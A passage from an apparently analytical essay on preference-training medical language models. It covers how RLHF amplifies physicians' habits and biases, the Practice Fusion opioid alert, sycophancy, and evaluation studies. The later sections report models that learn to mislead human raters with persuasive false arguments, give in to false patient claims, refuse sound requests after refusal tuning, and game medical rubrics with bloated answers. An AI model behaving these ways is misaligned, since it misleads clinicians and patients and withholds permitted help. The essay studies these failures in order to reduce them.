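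Jafari and colleagues recommend human review or more cautious behaviour on the topics that divided their psychiatrists most. Review works on a ward with a second doctor nearby, but someone who writes to a chatbot about suicide in the middle of the night may have no one else to ask. The psychiatrists also disagreed about what counts as cautious in that situation. Expert A might be satisfied with a response that only gives a crisis line and ends the conversation, while Expert B would worry that the person won't seek help again.

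## Finding habit, incentives and bias in expert preferences

Physicians who trained in the same hospitals, work under the same payment rules or hold the same false belief about certain patients may share many mistakes, and a vote among them can't remove those mistakes. Preference training can make such a mistake worse by turning a common leaning into advice the system gives nearly every time.

### How a habit becomes near-certain advice

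Suppose two antibiotics could treat an infection. One is customary, the other works better, and 70% of the physicians who compare them prefer the customary one. A reward model that matches this split gives the customary drug a lead of

$$\Delta = \ln\frac{0.7}{0.3} = \ln\frac{7}{3} \approx 0.85.$$

At the optimum of training with a drift penalty, the model's starting odds grow by a factor of $e^{\Delta/\beta}$:

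$$\frac{\pi^*(\text{customary})}{\pi^*(\text{better})} = \frac{\pi_0(\text{customary})}{\pi_0(\text{better})}\left(\frac{7}{3}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

If the model starts out recommending both drugs equally often, $\beta = 1$ gives odds of 7 to 3, so it recommends the customary drug 70% of the time, as the physicians do. With $\beta = 0.1$, the odds are $(7/3)^{10}$, or about 4,784 to 1. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) derives the general rule and reports that developers usually choose a $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.1. The table shows how often the trained model recommends the customary drug from an even start.

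| Physicians who prefer the customary drug | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 0.5$ | $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 60% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 70% | 70% | 84% | 99.98% |
| 80% | 80% | 94% | 99.9999% |

These figures assume that the reward model reproduces the physicians' split exactly, that the model can give only these two answers and starts out equally likely to give either, and that training runs to the optimum. Real training departs from all of these assumptions. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, sampled pairs of answers from two small models and found that the starting model was usually far more likely to write one answer than the other. If a model at first recommends the customary drug only 1% of the time, the calculation with $\beta = 0.1$ still raises that to 98%. If it starts at one in a million,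 it ends at about 0.5%. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, make the more general point that a model that is confident from the start changes little.

That protects patients only if the model initially gives the better drug a high probability. Language models learn from text that the medical profession wrote, so a model may well start with the profession's habits. A model that starts with a 90% probability of recommending the customary drug ends at 95% even with $\beta = 1$, although only 70% of physicians prefer that drug.

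Stopping training early weakens the effect, but Xiao and colleagues point out that it can't remove the bias, because training still moves the model towards the same target. Answers also differ in length, tone and detail, and these differences may affect the reward more than the choice of drug does.

A developer can amplify a habit without any further training. In best-of-*N* selection, the model writes *N* answers and the software shows the one with the highest reward. Shapira and colleagues show that this favours whatever is common among high-reward answers. If the reward depends only on the drug and the model is equally likely to recommend either of two drugs, the software selects the customary one unless all *N* answers recommend the other. It therefore recommends the customary drug 94% of the time with four answers and 99.998% with sixteen. In this case, a 51% preference for the customary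 drug has the same effect as a 90% one.

Slocum and colleagues note that amplifying the majority's preference can also help when the minority's choices are mostly random errors. Suppose physicians split 70 to 30 on each of 100 decisions, and the majority is right on 90 of them. A single physician is then right 66% of the time on average, and a model that always follows the majority is right 90% of the time. But on the other ten decisions, the model always gives the worse advice, which 30% of physicians would have avoided.

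The doctor's final check is weak in those ten decisions because most doctors share the habit. Without the system's advice, 70% would choose the customary drug, which is inferior. If half of the remaining 30% accept the advice, the share of patients who get that drug rises from 70% to 85%. A system can therefore lower $H$ overall while raising it for one group of patients.

Researchers have proposed training methods that preserve the split in experts' preferences. Slocum and colleagues add a separate setting for the diversity of the model's answers. Xiao and colleagues change the penalty so that the optimum matches the reward model's preferences, which brought two small models 29% and 41% closer to those preferences than standard RLHF did. Neither method corrects the experts' bad habits, so the developer still has to identify them. A model that copies the physicians perfectly still recommends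 the inferior drug 70% of the time.

### Habit and unequal treatment in ordinary care

Antibiotic prescribing gives some of the clearest evidence that clinical habit departs from good care. In England, the heaviest-prescribing fifth of practices prescribed significantly fewer antibiotics after receiving a letter saying that they prescribed more than 80% of practices in their area did. Prescribing also fell in a trial in Illinois, Massachusetts and southern California, where software asked doctors to type a reason for each antibiotic into the patient's record, which colleagues could read. Neither the letter nor the software changed patients' illnesses, so medical need can't explain all of the earlier prescriptions, though patients presumably needed some of the antibiotics that they no longer got.

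The layout of a menu can affect which treatments clinicians choose. Researchers gave primary-care clinicians written cases in which antibiotics were inappropriate, along with a list of treatments. Choices of aggressive treatments such as broad-spectrum antibiotics fell by 11.5% when the menu grouped those treatments together instead of listing each one separately. A labelling screen is also a menu, so its layout could influence experts' preferences in the same way.

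Some treatment habits vary with the patient's race or sex. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) reviews the evidence on pain, which has no objective test. One study it cites found that half of a sample of White medical students and residents believed at least some false claims about biological differences between Black and White people. Those who did rated a Black patient's pain lower and made less accurate treatment recommendations. In an emergency department where men and women reported similar pain, 60% of women and 67% of men received a painkiller, and 45% of women and 56% of men received an opioid.

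Prescribing opioids less often isn't always worse care, since these drugs can cause addiction. But rating a patient's pain lower because of a false belief about race is a mistake, whatever the doctor then prescribes. Racial differences also appear in cancer care, where undertreatment is easier to recognise. *Building Trust in Clinical LLMs* (2025) cites evidence that Black patients with colon and rectal cancer were less likely than White patients to receive chemotherapy and radiation.

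If physicians with these habits label training data, the reward model may learn from their choices that a weaker painkiller suits some patients better. Deleting race from the record may not prevent this, because a name, an address or a doctor's choice of words can reveal a patient's race.

### Payment and fear of blame

A physician's choice can also reflect how insurers pay and fear of being sued. Singh and colleagues describe a 67-year-old with heart failure who should start an SGLT2 inhibitor. If the insurer pays per visit, referring the patient to a cardiologist generates more billable visits. The referral also relieves the primary-care clinician of a perceived legal risk, and nobody is penalised if treatment starts months late. If the insurer pays for good results instead, starting the drug promptly also makes financial sense.

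Payment affects clinicians' advice slowly, by shaping what their organisation builds. The evidence doesn't suggest that clinicians check each patient's insurance and adjust their advice. A clinic paid for results has a reason to hire pharmacists, write dosing protocols and set up monitoring. Without these, which may be the case at a clinic paid for visits, clinicians refer patients because they can't safely start the drug themselves. In the data, these referrals look like an ordinary clinical preference.

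Singh and colleagues want the reward model to take the payment contract as an input, so that the same action can earn different rewards under different contracts. This could help explain past choices, but if used carelessly, the contract input would also teach the system to recommend referrals for patients whose insurers pay by the visit, even when their hearts are no different from other patients'. A developer could instead include the contract when fitting the model, then hold the contract fixed when the system gives advice.

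The fixed contract shouldn't simply be the one that pays for results, because that contract also creates distortions. In the model contract that Singh and colleagues favour, a clinic is paid if a patient reaches a target, such as a certain blood pressure, within a year. The clinic then gains little from helping a patient who will improve but still miss the target.

### Practice Fusion: a recommendation for sale

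Practice Fusion, which supplied electronic health-record software to American doctors, sold influence over its decision-support system. An opioid manufacturer paid it nearly $1 million to create an alert that would prompt doctors to prescribe the manufacturer's extended-release opioids, according to the law firm Covington's *Electronic Health Record Company Settles Department of Justice Kickback Probe* (2020). The manufacturer was Purdue Pharma, which makes OxyContin.

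*The Impact of Manipulated CDS Algorithm on Opioid Prescribing Decision* (Li and Zhou, 2025) describes how Practice Fusion's alert worked. The software first asked doctors to record a pain score. If a patient scored four or higher twice within four months, or a questionnaire led to a diagnosis of chronic pain, it opened a menu of treatments. Practice Fusion listed "Opioid Therapy" on this menu beside reasonable alternatives taken from an article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The option appeared even for patients whose pain was mild or short-lived, contrary to the warnings on the drugs' labels. The alert did not disclose that Purdue had paid for it. It appeared more than 230 million times between July 2016 and spring 2019.

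Li and Zhou compared 5,401 physicians who had adopted Practice Fusion before the alert existed with about 51,700 physicians in the same areas and specialties who used other software. The table shows the average number of Medicare prescription claims for long-acting opioids per physician per year.

| | 2013–2015 (before) | 2016–2018 (alert active) | 2019–2021 (after) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice Fusion users | 16.2 | 13.7 | 9.5 |
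| Other physicians | 17.5 | 13.9 | 8.7 |

Prescribing fell in both groups as the authorities tightened their advice on opioids, but it fell more slowly among Practice Fusion users. After adjusting for differences between physicians, areas and patients, Li and Zhou estimate that the users made 5.9% more long-acting opioid claims than they otherwise would have while the alert was active, and 11.6% more in the three years after it disappeared.

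The physicians chose their own software, so another difference between the groups could explain part of this, but several results make that less likely. The groups had followed similar trends before the alert. Practice Fusion users didn't prescribe more short-acting opioids, which the alert didn't promote. The effect also persisted among physicians who moved or changed employers, so it wasn't just addicted patients returning to the same doctor. The estimate is larger after the alert ended, which is still odd. Li and Zhou attribute this to a habit that grew with each year of exposure and then stayed, which fits their year-by-year results, but other physicians may also have responded faster to the new advice.

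The evidence of harm to patients is less direct. Areas with 1% more Practice Fusion users had 0.48% more Medicare patients who needed treatment for opioid abuse in 2020 and 2021. This correlation across areas doesn't show that the alert caused any particular person's addiction.

Practice Fusion admitted to the scheme and agreed to pay $145 million, according to the US Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*. Covington describes the case as the department's first criminal action against a health-records company.

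The software in this case wasn't trained on preferences. *Can AI Distort Human Capital?* (Li and Zhou, 2024), an earlier draft of the study, describes it as following fixed rules. The case is still relevant because the software's influence on the physicians outlasted its alerts. If a developer had recruited some of them in 2020 to compare answers about pain, they would have seen no alerts and had no payments to declare, but many would still have leaned towards the sponsor's drug. A conflict-of-interest form couldn't have revealed this, because the physicians didn't know that anyone had influenced them.

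Secrecy seems to have been important. In the 2024 draft, physicians who had knowingly accepted meals and other benefits from Purdue did not keep prescribing more after the benefits stopped. In the later version, the lasting effect was smaller in states where the public paid more attention to the settlement, while state limits on opioid prescribing made no clear difference. Telling experts about an influence before they label cases may therefore help, but only if the developer knows about it.

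### Cost as a stand-in for need

A training signal can also mislead when nobody has tampered with it. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial score that American health systems used to select patients for extra help, such as more attention from nurses. The health systems wanted to find the patients with the greatest medical needs, but the developer had trained the score to predict the cost of each patient's care, because cost is easy to measure and usually higher for sicker people.

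Black patients had less access to care, so health systems spent less on them than on equally sick White patients. The score therefore rated them as less needy. Obermeyer and colleagues studied the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one hospital. At the score that qualified a patient for the programme automatically, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients averaged 3.8. In a simulation that removed this gap, the share of Black patients among those who qualified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

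This is proxy-label bias, in which the label in the training data stands in for what the developer cares about, and the two differ more for some people than for others. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that the score would have passed a conventional validity check, because cost is reliable and well measured. But even a perfect prediction of cost would have underestimated the needs of Black patients.

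Expert preference is also a proxy label, used in place of what would be best for the patient. A reward model can predict physicians' choices very accurately while learning every bias in them. Developers often report high accuracy on new comparisons, but this shows only that the model has learned what physicians prefer.

The manufacturer confirmed the score's bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients, then worked with the researchers to change the label to a combination of cost and health. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, this reduced the bias by 86% on one measure. A developer of a preference-trained system could similarly combine expert judgements with a direct measure of health, such as whether the infection cleared, although that brings back the difficulties of learning from outcomes.

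### Knowledge behind a habit

Departing from a guideline is sometimes justified, because physicians see and hear things that are never recorded. A doctor who knows that a patient isn't taking the tablets, for example, has good reason to reject advice to add another. A whole hospital's habit can also be justified. If resistant bacteria are common on its wards, its physicians may be right to prefer a broad antibiotic that national guidelines reserve for exceptions, and a developer who treated this preference as an error and corrected it could cause deaths.

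A prescribing habit that reflects clinical knowledge should vary with the facts of the case. Physicians who prescribe a broad-spectrum antibiotic mainly to patients with a recent hospital stay are probably responding to the risk of resistance, while those who prescribe it to almost everyone probably aren't. A developer can test this by showing physicians the same case with and without the recent stay. A habit that is right at one hospital can also be wrong at another, so a system that learned it from the first may be dangerous elsewhere.

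The other argument for expert preferences is that physicians may judge better than they act. In a blinded comparison, a clinician who refers patients because of inexperience with SGLT2 inhibitors could choose the drug without having to carry out the treatment. The clinician also wouldn't be short of time, lose income or risk a lawsuit. Where circumstances cause the bad habit, preferences that experts state outside the clinic may be better training data than records of what they did. This is also a reason to prefer them to overrides, which can lead to the suppression bias described earlier.

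However, a blinded comparison can't correct a mistaken belief. If Li and Zhou are right that the Practice Fusion alert changed what physicians believed about opioids, those physicians would have brought that belief to any comparison. Fear of blame can persist too. The surgeons in *CLR-voyance* worried about negligence even though they were only comparing answers in a study. Menu layout can also affect choices outside real care, since the clinicians whose choices changed with it were judging written cases.

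To find out how much of a habit comes from circumstances, a developer could ask physicians to compare treatments for cases resembling their own past patients, and then check what they prescribed at the time. If most prefer a narrow-spectrum antibiotic in the comparisons but prescribed a broad-spectrum one on the ward, something about the ward is probably responsible, and the comparisons are the better signal. If they chose the broad-spectrum drug both times, the developer needs evidence from outside this group of physicians.

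### Checking the preference data

*A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* suggests asking whether the prediction target is a suitable proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. For preference data, a developer can start by sorting the comparisons by type of decision and calculating how often experts prefer the option that the guideline recommends. Decisions with low agreement are worth investigating, but low agreement doesn't show whether the experts or the guideline are right, especially when the guideline itself relies on expert opinion.

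Outcomes are harder to use, because comparing patients who did and didn't get the customary drug would bring back the AI Clinician's confounding problem. A fairer comparison uses patients whose treatment depended partly on chance. For example, it could compare patients who arrived when a doctor who favours the customary drug was on duty with those who arrived during another doctor's shift. This works only if the patients are similar across shifts and the doctors don't differ in other ways that affect outcomes.

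A developer can test for bias by changing only the patient's race or sex and checking whether the answer changes. Young and Matthews did this with 17 models in 24 configurations, using six cases of their own and 50 written by clinicians. They tested four races and two sexes, sometimes stating them directly and sometimes giving only a name. They included the name-only version because a model may be more careful when the prompt mentions race.

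In the larger of their two studies, none of the 1,386 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference after correction for the number of tests. All differences in pain ratings were equivalent to zero within a margin of one point on a ten-point scale. The results for opioids were less precise, and the smaller study could have missed a difference of about 20 percentage points. Differences between configurations were much larger. For the same White male patients, the share of responses recommending the high opioid dose ranged from 6% to 93%.

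This is encouraging for preference training, since developers of current chat models use it widely. Young and Matthews also note that an older audit found unequal pain treatment in GPT-2 and GPT-3, which predate such training. But much else changed between those models and current ones, and the new study did not compare a model before and after preference training. Bias does appear in some other tasks. In an audit of emergency triage, changing the patient's gender altered between 9.9% and 43.8% of answers, depending on the model. Another audit, which used patient outcomes, found that a psychiatric history or homelessness led to harmful changes in priority, while race, language and insurance did not.

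Such percentages mean little without a noise floor, the rate at which a model changes its answer when nothing in the prompt has changed. Young and Matthews cite a clinical system that changed its answer in 2.2% of repeated decisions about intensive care and 17.9% of repeated decisions about caution with controlled drugs. For the second kind of decision, a swap that changed 15% of answers would be no evidence of bias. They recommend giving the original and swapped cases the same random seed, using several names per group and testing the exact configuration that people will use. Kusner and Loftus add in *The long road to fairer algorithms* (2020) that such tests can underestimate discrimination, because a name is much easier to change than the other ways group membership affects a person's life.

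These audits test a model's answers, but a developer should also test the reward model, because training can magnify a bias too small to notice in the experts' choices. Suppose clinicians prefer the stronger of two painkillers 52.5% of the time for men and 50% of the time for women with identical symptoms. The reward model then scores the stronger drug 0.1 higher than the weaker one for men, and scores the two equally for women. If the model being trained starts out recommending each drug equally often, training with $\beta = 0.1$ leads it to recommend the stronger drug to 73% of men and 50% of women.

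The developer would need roughly 6,300 comparisons for each sex to have an 80% chance of detecting a 2.5-point difference in the clinicians' choices at the usual 5% significance level. Running the reward model on thousands of swapped cases costs far less. A gap of 0.1 in the model's output deserves attention whether it came from the clinicians or from chance, because it will affect training either way. The developer can then add training pairs that reward equal treatment. Young and Matthews mention a team that proposed a form of preference optimisation for this purpose.

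Developers can test whether payment influences physicians' preferences by having them compare the same two answers after reading either that the clinic earns money per visit or that it receives a fixed sum per patient. Their preference should change only if the payment affects what the patient can get or afford. Physicians may guess the purpose of this test, so developers can also compare the choices of physicians who work under different payment systems. These groups differ in other ways, so a gap between them is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove that money caused it. Developers should run the same test on the trained system and also vary the order and grouping of the options.

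To find bad habits, reviewers should spend some of their time on cases in which a large majority of experts prefers something that good trials have found to be inferior or useless. Developers usually send disputed cases for review and accept the ones on which experts agree, so they can miss bad habits that most experts share. If 90% of physicians prefer a drug, the calculation with $\beta = 0.1$ gives it odds of about 3.5 billion to 1, so if the majority is wrong, the system will almost never recommend the better option.

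The reviewers should include people who don't share the habit, such as a pharmacist, a physician from another country or someone who specialises in assessing trials. They can ask the experts what about the patient justifies the choice. If the experts name a fact, the developer should collect the judgements again on versions of the case with and without that fact. If they can't, and the trials included similar patients, the developer should train the system on the trial evidence for that decision instead of the experts' vote.

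## Training medical models on preferences and checking what changed

Several studies compare medical models before and after training on preferences. The training usually raised the score it was meant to improve, but it also changed things that the score didn't measure.

### Exam answers, triage labels and summaries

In *Fine-Tuning Methods for Large Language Models in Clinical Medicine*, Savage, Ma and colleagues (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning (SFT) alone with SFT followed by direct preference optimization (DPO). They used two small models, Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) and Mistral (7 billion), and fewer than 5,000 training examples per task, because a single hospital could rarely collect many more.

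| Task | Model | Original | SFT | SFT, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical reasoning (% correct) | Llama | 7 | 28 | 36 |
| | Mistral | 22 | 33 | 40 |
| Who should answer a patient's message (F1) | Llama | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| | Mistral | 0.49 | 0.52 or 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Whether the message is urgent (F1) | Llama | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| | Mistral | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Recognising a urinary infection (F1) | Llama | 0.63 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
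| | Mistral | 0.73 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Summarising a hospital stay (1 to 5) | Llama | 4.11 | 4.21 | 4.34 |
| | Mistral | 3.93 | 3.98 | 4.08 |

(The paper's abstract and main text disagree about one of Mistral's scores.)

DPO improved clinical reasoning in both models, and neither gain is likely to be due to chance. Both models also got better at deciding whether a physician or a medical assistant should answer a message. On urgency, Llama clearly improved and Mistral got slightly worse, though Mistral's drop could easily be chance. SFT alone was enough for recognising a urinary infection, which follows a simple written rule.

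These preference pairs were all built without an expert comparing two answers. For clinical reasoning, the preferred answer was the correct answer to a medical exam question, and the rejected one was a wrong option picked at random. For triage, one physician labeled all the messages, and the label that physician didn't choose became the rejected one. For summaries, the preferred text came from GPT-4 and the rejected text from Llama 2, a weaker model.

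The study provides little evidence about expert preference itself. The reasoning result shows that wrong answers are useful for training when the right answer is already known. Triage had only two possible labels, so naming the rejected one added no information to the physician's choice, and the gain must have come from how DPO uses a label. The team also excluded a quarter of the 2,400 messages because they were ambiguous or needed no reply, but expert judgement would have mattered most for the ambiguous ones. GPT-4 both wrote the preferred summaries and graded the models' summaries, so the higher scores may partly reflect that the models had learned to write like GPT-4.

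Savage and colleagues suggest that SFT strengthens simple word associations while DPO teaches more complex patterns. Their results fit this idea but don't test it.

### Infertility treatment

In *The Alignment Paradox of Medical Large Language Models in Infertility Care*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) used 8,201 records of real treatment decisions from one Chinese hospital. They trained an 8-billion-parameter medical model with SFT, then trained copies of it further with DPO or GRPO. Given a patient's test results and history, each model had to name the type of infertility, make an initial diagnosis, choose among 11 forms of assisted reproduction, pick a drug regimen to stimulate the ovaries, and set a starting dose.

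| Agreement with the hospital's records (%) | SFT | SFT, then DPO | SFT, then GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of infertility | 92.6 | 92.2 | 92.6 |
| Form of assisted reproduction | 73.8 | 75.0 | 76.5 |
| Stimulation regimen | 63.7 | 60.9 | 62.4 |
| Average of these three | 76.7 | 76.0 | 77.1 |
| Initial diagnosis, at least one match | 87.5 | 41.3 | 89.4 |
| Initial diagnosis, all matched | 16.1 | 4.6 | 20.3 |

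After DPO, the share of cases in which the model named any of the recorded diagnoses fell by more than half. The average fell by less than one percentage point, so a developer who looked only at the average would have missed the larger drop.

Liu and colleagues think this happened because the text shared by the two answers in each pair obscured the useful differences. They didn't test this, and the way they built the pairs suggests another possible cause. Every pair had the physicians' recorded decision as the preferred answer and the SFT model's own answer as the rejected one. In 300 of the 1,678 cases, the SFT answer already matched the record on both the form of treatment and the regimen, but DPO still trained the model against it. Since the DPO loss can fall while both answers become less likely, this may have pushed the model away from sound diagnoses.

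Physicians specialising in reproductive medicine then reviewed 100 cases without knowing where each answer came from. They saw answers from the SFT and GRPO models and one based on the original physicians' plan, but none from the DPO model. They chose the SFT answer as best in 51.2% of comparisons, the GRPO answer in 26.2% and the original plan in 22.7%. They also rated the SFT model slightly higher than the GRPO model for reasoning (4.17 against 4.08 out of 5) and for the feasibility of its treatment plans (4.21 against 4.09). However, they found invented or irrelevant information more often in the SFT model's answers (18.6%) than in the GRPO model's (15.0%). The paper reports no test of whether that last difference could be due to chance.

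Liu and colleagues attribute the physicians' choice to the GRPO reward, which covered only the final decisions and so did nothing to keep the model's explanations clear. That is plausible, but the reward doesn't explain every change. GRPO improved the initial diagnosis, although the reward didn't cover it, and made the rewarded choice of regimen slightly worse.

The reviewers' low opinion of the original plans makes the accuracy scores hard to interpret. The SFT model had disagreed with the records on the form of treatment in 26% of test cases and on the regimen in 36%. If the records were right, the reviewers may have been choosing well-explained mistakes, but if the reviewers were right, the model was marked down for improving on the decisions it was trained on. The study can't settle this because it measured accuracy as agreement with past decisions at one hospital and didn't count pregnancies,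 births or cases of ovarian hyperstimulation, a potentially severe reaction to the drugs.

### A wider margin with little more accuracy

Rahman, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *MedLLM*, applied DPO to a medical model with only 0.1 billion parameters, pairing correct exam answers with incorrect ones. They measured the margin between the two,

$$m = \log \pi(\text{correct}) - \log \pi(\text{incorrect}),$$

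and found that its average rose from 0.10 to 0.54. A typical correct answer went from 1.1 times as probable as a wrong one to 1.7 times. Average accuracy on four medical tests rose only from 37.0% to 38.4%.

These results are compatible because a margin can widen without any answer changing. Multiplying every margin by 5.2 would have produced the same average and left the model's first choice unchanged on every question. DPO did somewhat more than this, but it mainly strengthened leanings the model already had. The model is far too small for clinical use and scored 28.1% on a test of clinical cases where guessing gets 25%. A larger system that changed in the same way would give doctors firmer recommendations that were hardly any better.

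### Over-optimisation and persuasive errors

Suppose the reward $r$ for an answer is the sum of its true quality $q$ and the judge's error $e$:

$$r = q + e.$$

Training can raise the reward $r$ by improving the answers or by finding answers that the judge overrates. The judge can be a reward model, a language model with a rubric, or a hurried physician. If overrated answers are easier to find than better ones, much of the gain in $r$ will come from them, and quality may fall while $r$ rises.

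Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether ordinary RLHF makes wrong answers more convincing to people. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers. Readers had three minutes to decide whether each answer was right. When the reward model was based on the public's choices between chatbot answers, approval rose by 9.4 percentage points, while correctness barely changed. On questions the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, the share of wrong answers that readers accepted rose from 46.7% to 70.2%.

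The trained model had learned to select or invent supporting evidence and to build consistent arguments for false conclusions. In a similar experiment with computer programs, it learned to write code that passed simple tests, contained fewer of the mistakes people usually look for, and was harder to read. The rate at which reviewers accepted wrong programs rose by 18.3 points.

Wen and colleagues also used a reward model trained on more careful judgements, which people had made without a time limit, and readers' acceptance of wrong answers still rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. A detector that examines a model's internal activity did no better than chance on these errors, although it had been almost perfect at finding flaws that researchers had planted.

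The readers were mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and the models are old, so the size of the effect on physicians is unknown. But physicians may also be susceptible, since those who labelled data for ClinAlign had only a minute or two per task. More persuasive errors can do harm even when accuracy stays constant. If a system is wrong in 10 cases out of 100 and doctors accept wrong advice at the rates just given, the number of patients who receive the wrong treatment rises from 4.1 to 6.5 per 100.

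### Agreement with a false premise

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user even when that makes its answers less accurate. Models can learn it from preference data, because people like answers that agree with them. *PARROT* (2025) describes an analysis by Sharma and colleagues of about 15,000 comparisons, in which answers that matched the user's beliefs were about 6% more likely to be chosen. Training can magnify this small advantage, just as it magnifies a prescribing habit. If people prefer the agreeing answer in 53% of otherwise equal comparisons, training with $\beta = 0.1$ raises a model's rate of agreement from 50% to 77%.

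*The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 1,391 cases. A simulated patient described the symptoms, then insisted on a wrong diagnosis for three turns without adding any medical facts. The models adopted that diagnosis in 23.2% of conversations, and in 32.1% when it was close to the right one. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, the free models of two popular chat assistants at the time, did best, adopting 10.7% and 15.7% of the close diagnoses. Some models also accepted diseases the researchers had made up. Gemma 3, an open model from Google, did so half the time, while Claude Sonnet 5 never did.

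Manoranjan and colleagues cite the case of a man with leukaemia who refused treatment in 2025 after an AI system supported his false belief that he had a rare complication. By the time he agreed to treatment, it was too late, and he died.

Counting only how often a model adopts the patient's diagnosis leaves out another 19.5% of conversations, in which the models moved to a third diagnosis. A patient who expressed doubt without naming a disease changed the leading diagnosis more often than most patients who named one. Some of these changes may have corrected a wrong first answer, but no new evidence justified them.

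Doctors using a decision-support system will also challenge its advice. In *Why LLMs Give In*, Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026) ran 1.2 million trials with five open models and 500 medical questions. The models gave in 7.0% of the time when a user made a false claim after a correct answer, and 2.5% of the time when the claim came with the original question. These rates are much lower than in the diagnosis study, where patients pushed three times and the cases were harder. After the model had answered, the odds of giving in were 2.62 times as high for a user who claimed to be a physician as for a layperson.

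It often makes sense to give a physician's view more weight, because physicians are right more often than laypeople. But a decision-support system exists partly to catch physicians' mistakes. If the doctor treating the woman with pneumonia insists that her kidneys can handle a full dose, the system needs to point to the blood test that shows otherwise.

Neither study compares a model before and after preference training, so they can't show how much of the sycophancy that training caused. Further training can also reduce sycophancy. MedGemma, a version of Gemma 3 with extra medical training, changed its leading diagnosis in 48.3% of conversations about a wrong diagnosis close to the correct one, compared with 79.2% for Gemma 3. In the trials by Ping and colleagues, including the verified answer in the model's instructions lowered the rate of giving in from 7.8% to 6.3% when the challenge came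 after the model's answer, and from 3.7% to 1.3% when the false claim came with the question.

### Excess caution and reassurance

Training a model to resist false claims can make it refuse sound requests. In *When helpfulness backfires*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) asked models to write about why one drug was better than another when both names referred to the same drug, such as acetaminophen and Tylenol. GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini complied in all 50 cases, although earlier tests had shown they could match the names. When the models were told they could refuse and reminded to recall the facts first, GPT-4 and GPT-4o refused for the right reason 94% of the time.

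The researchers also fine-tuned two models on 300 examples of such refusals. On similar requests about cancer drugs, which weren't in the training data, GPT-4o-mini's refusal rate rose from 12% to 100% and Llama 3 8B's from 30% to 99%. Scores on general knowledge tests hardly changed. But out of 20 reasonable requests, the tuned GPT-4o-mini complied with only 15 and the tuned Llama with 12.

Chen and colleagues consider this a good balance because the models explained their refusals. Twenty requests are too few for a precise estimate, but a system that refused a quarter of sound questions would be a poor adviser. Doctors might also get used to dismissing its objections, including ones that could save a patient.

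People also like reassurance, which can displace medical content. Tsai and Chen (2025), in *Balancing Knowledge Delivery and Emotional Comfort in Healthcare Conversational Systems*, had a language model rewrite doctors' online replies in a more soothing tone, then used DPO with the rewrites as preferred and the originals as rejected. An automatic score for comforting language rose from 0.54 to 0.67, compared with 0.64 after SFT on the same rewrites. The DPO model scored lower than the SFT model (23.8 against 27.3) on word overlap with the doctors' own replies, a crude measure of medical content. Many of the original replies were curt, so some extra warmth was probably an improvement, but the method still uses a doctor's actual advice as the example to avoid.

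*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) found that training for warmth increased errors, especially when the user had stated a false belief. Comfort can also be bad treatment in itself. *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders* gives the example of a patient who asks whether touching a door handle could have given them HIV. A skilled therapist would help the patient discover that the feared event doesn't happen. A model tuned on human ratings may instead list unlikely ways of catching the virus and add soothing words, which reinforces the fear. A rater who sees only that reply could easily find it kind and thorough.

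### Longer answers that score higher

Rubrics make the reward easier to inspect, but a model can still exploit them. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes training a small Qwen3 model (4 billion parameters) with GRPO on medical rubrics, with the usual weighted sum of criteria as the reward. The study gave the model two scores on HealthBench. "Coverage" was based on criteria written for each conversation, and "appropriateness" was based on criteria that physicians had agreed on and that the training didn't use, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly.

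Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The answers became four times as long. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, including one against burying the referral in text.

A weighted sum encourages this because the reward for meeting a criterion doesn't depend on how hard it is to meet. Suppose a rubric for the pneumonia case has two equally weighted criteria, the right dose and a reminder to drink fluids, and the model meets each 30% of the time. If it learns to add the reminder to every answer, its expected score rises from 0.30 to $(0.30 + 1)/2 = 0.65$, even though it gets the dose right no more often. If the reward requires both criteria, and meeting one is independent of meeting the other, the same change raises the expected score from $0.3 \times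 0.3 = 0.09$ to 0.30, and the model can then raise it further only by getting the dose right more often.

The researchers tested this idea and several other remedies.

| Training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum with half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum with different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Same criteria, in groups that must be met together | 34.9 | 33.8 |
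| One overall score for the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups, each with a condition that cancels its credit | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Shortening the answers by 42% hardly helped, so length was mostly a symptom of the problem. A stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model restored appropriateness, but only by preventing the model from learning much. Grouping the criteria recovered about a third of the loss, and even the best reward left the model well below its starting level.

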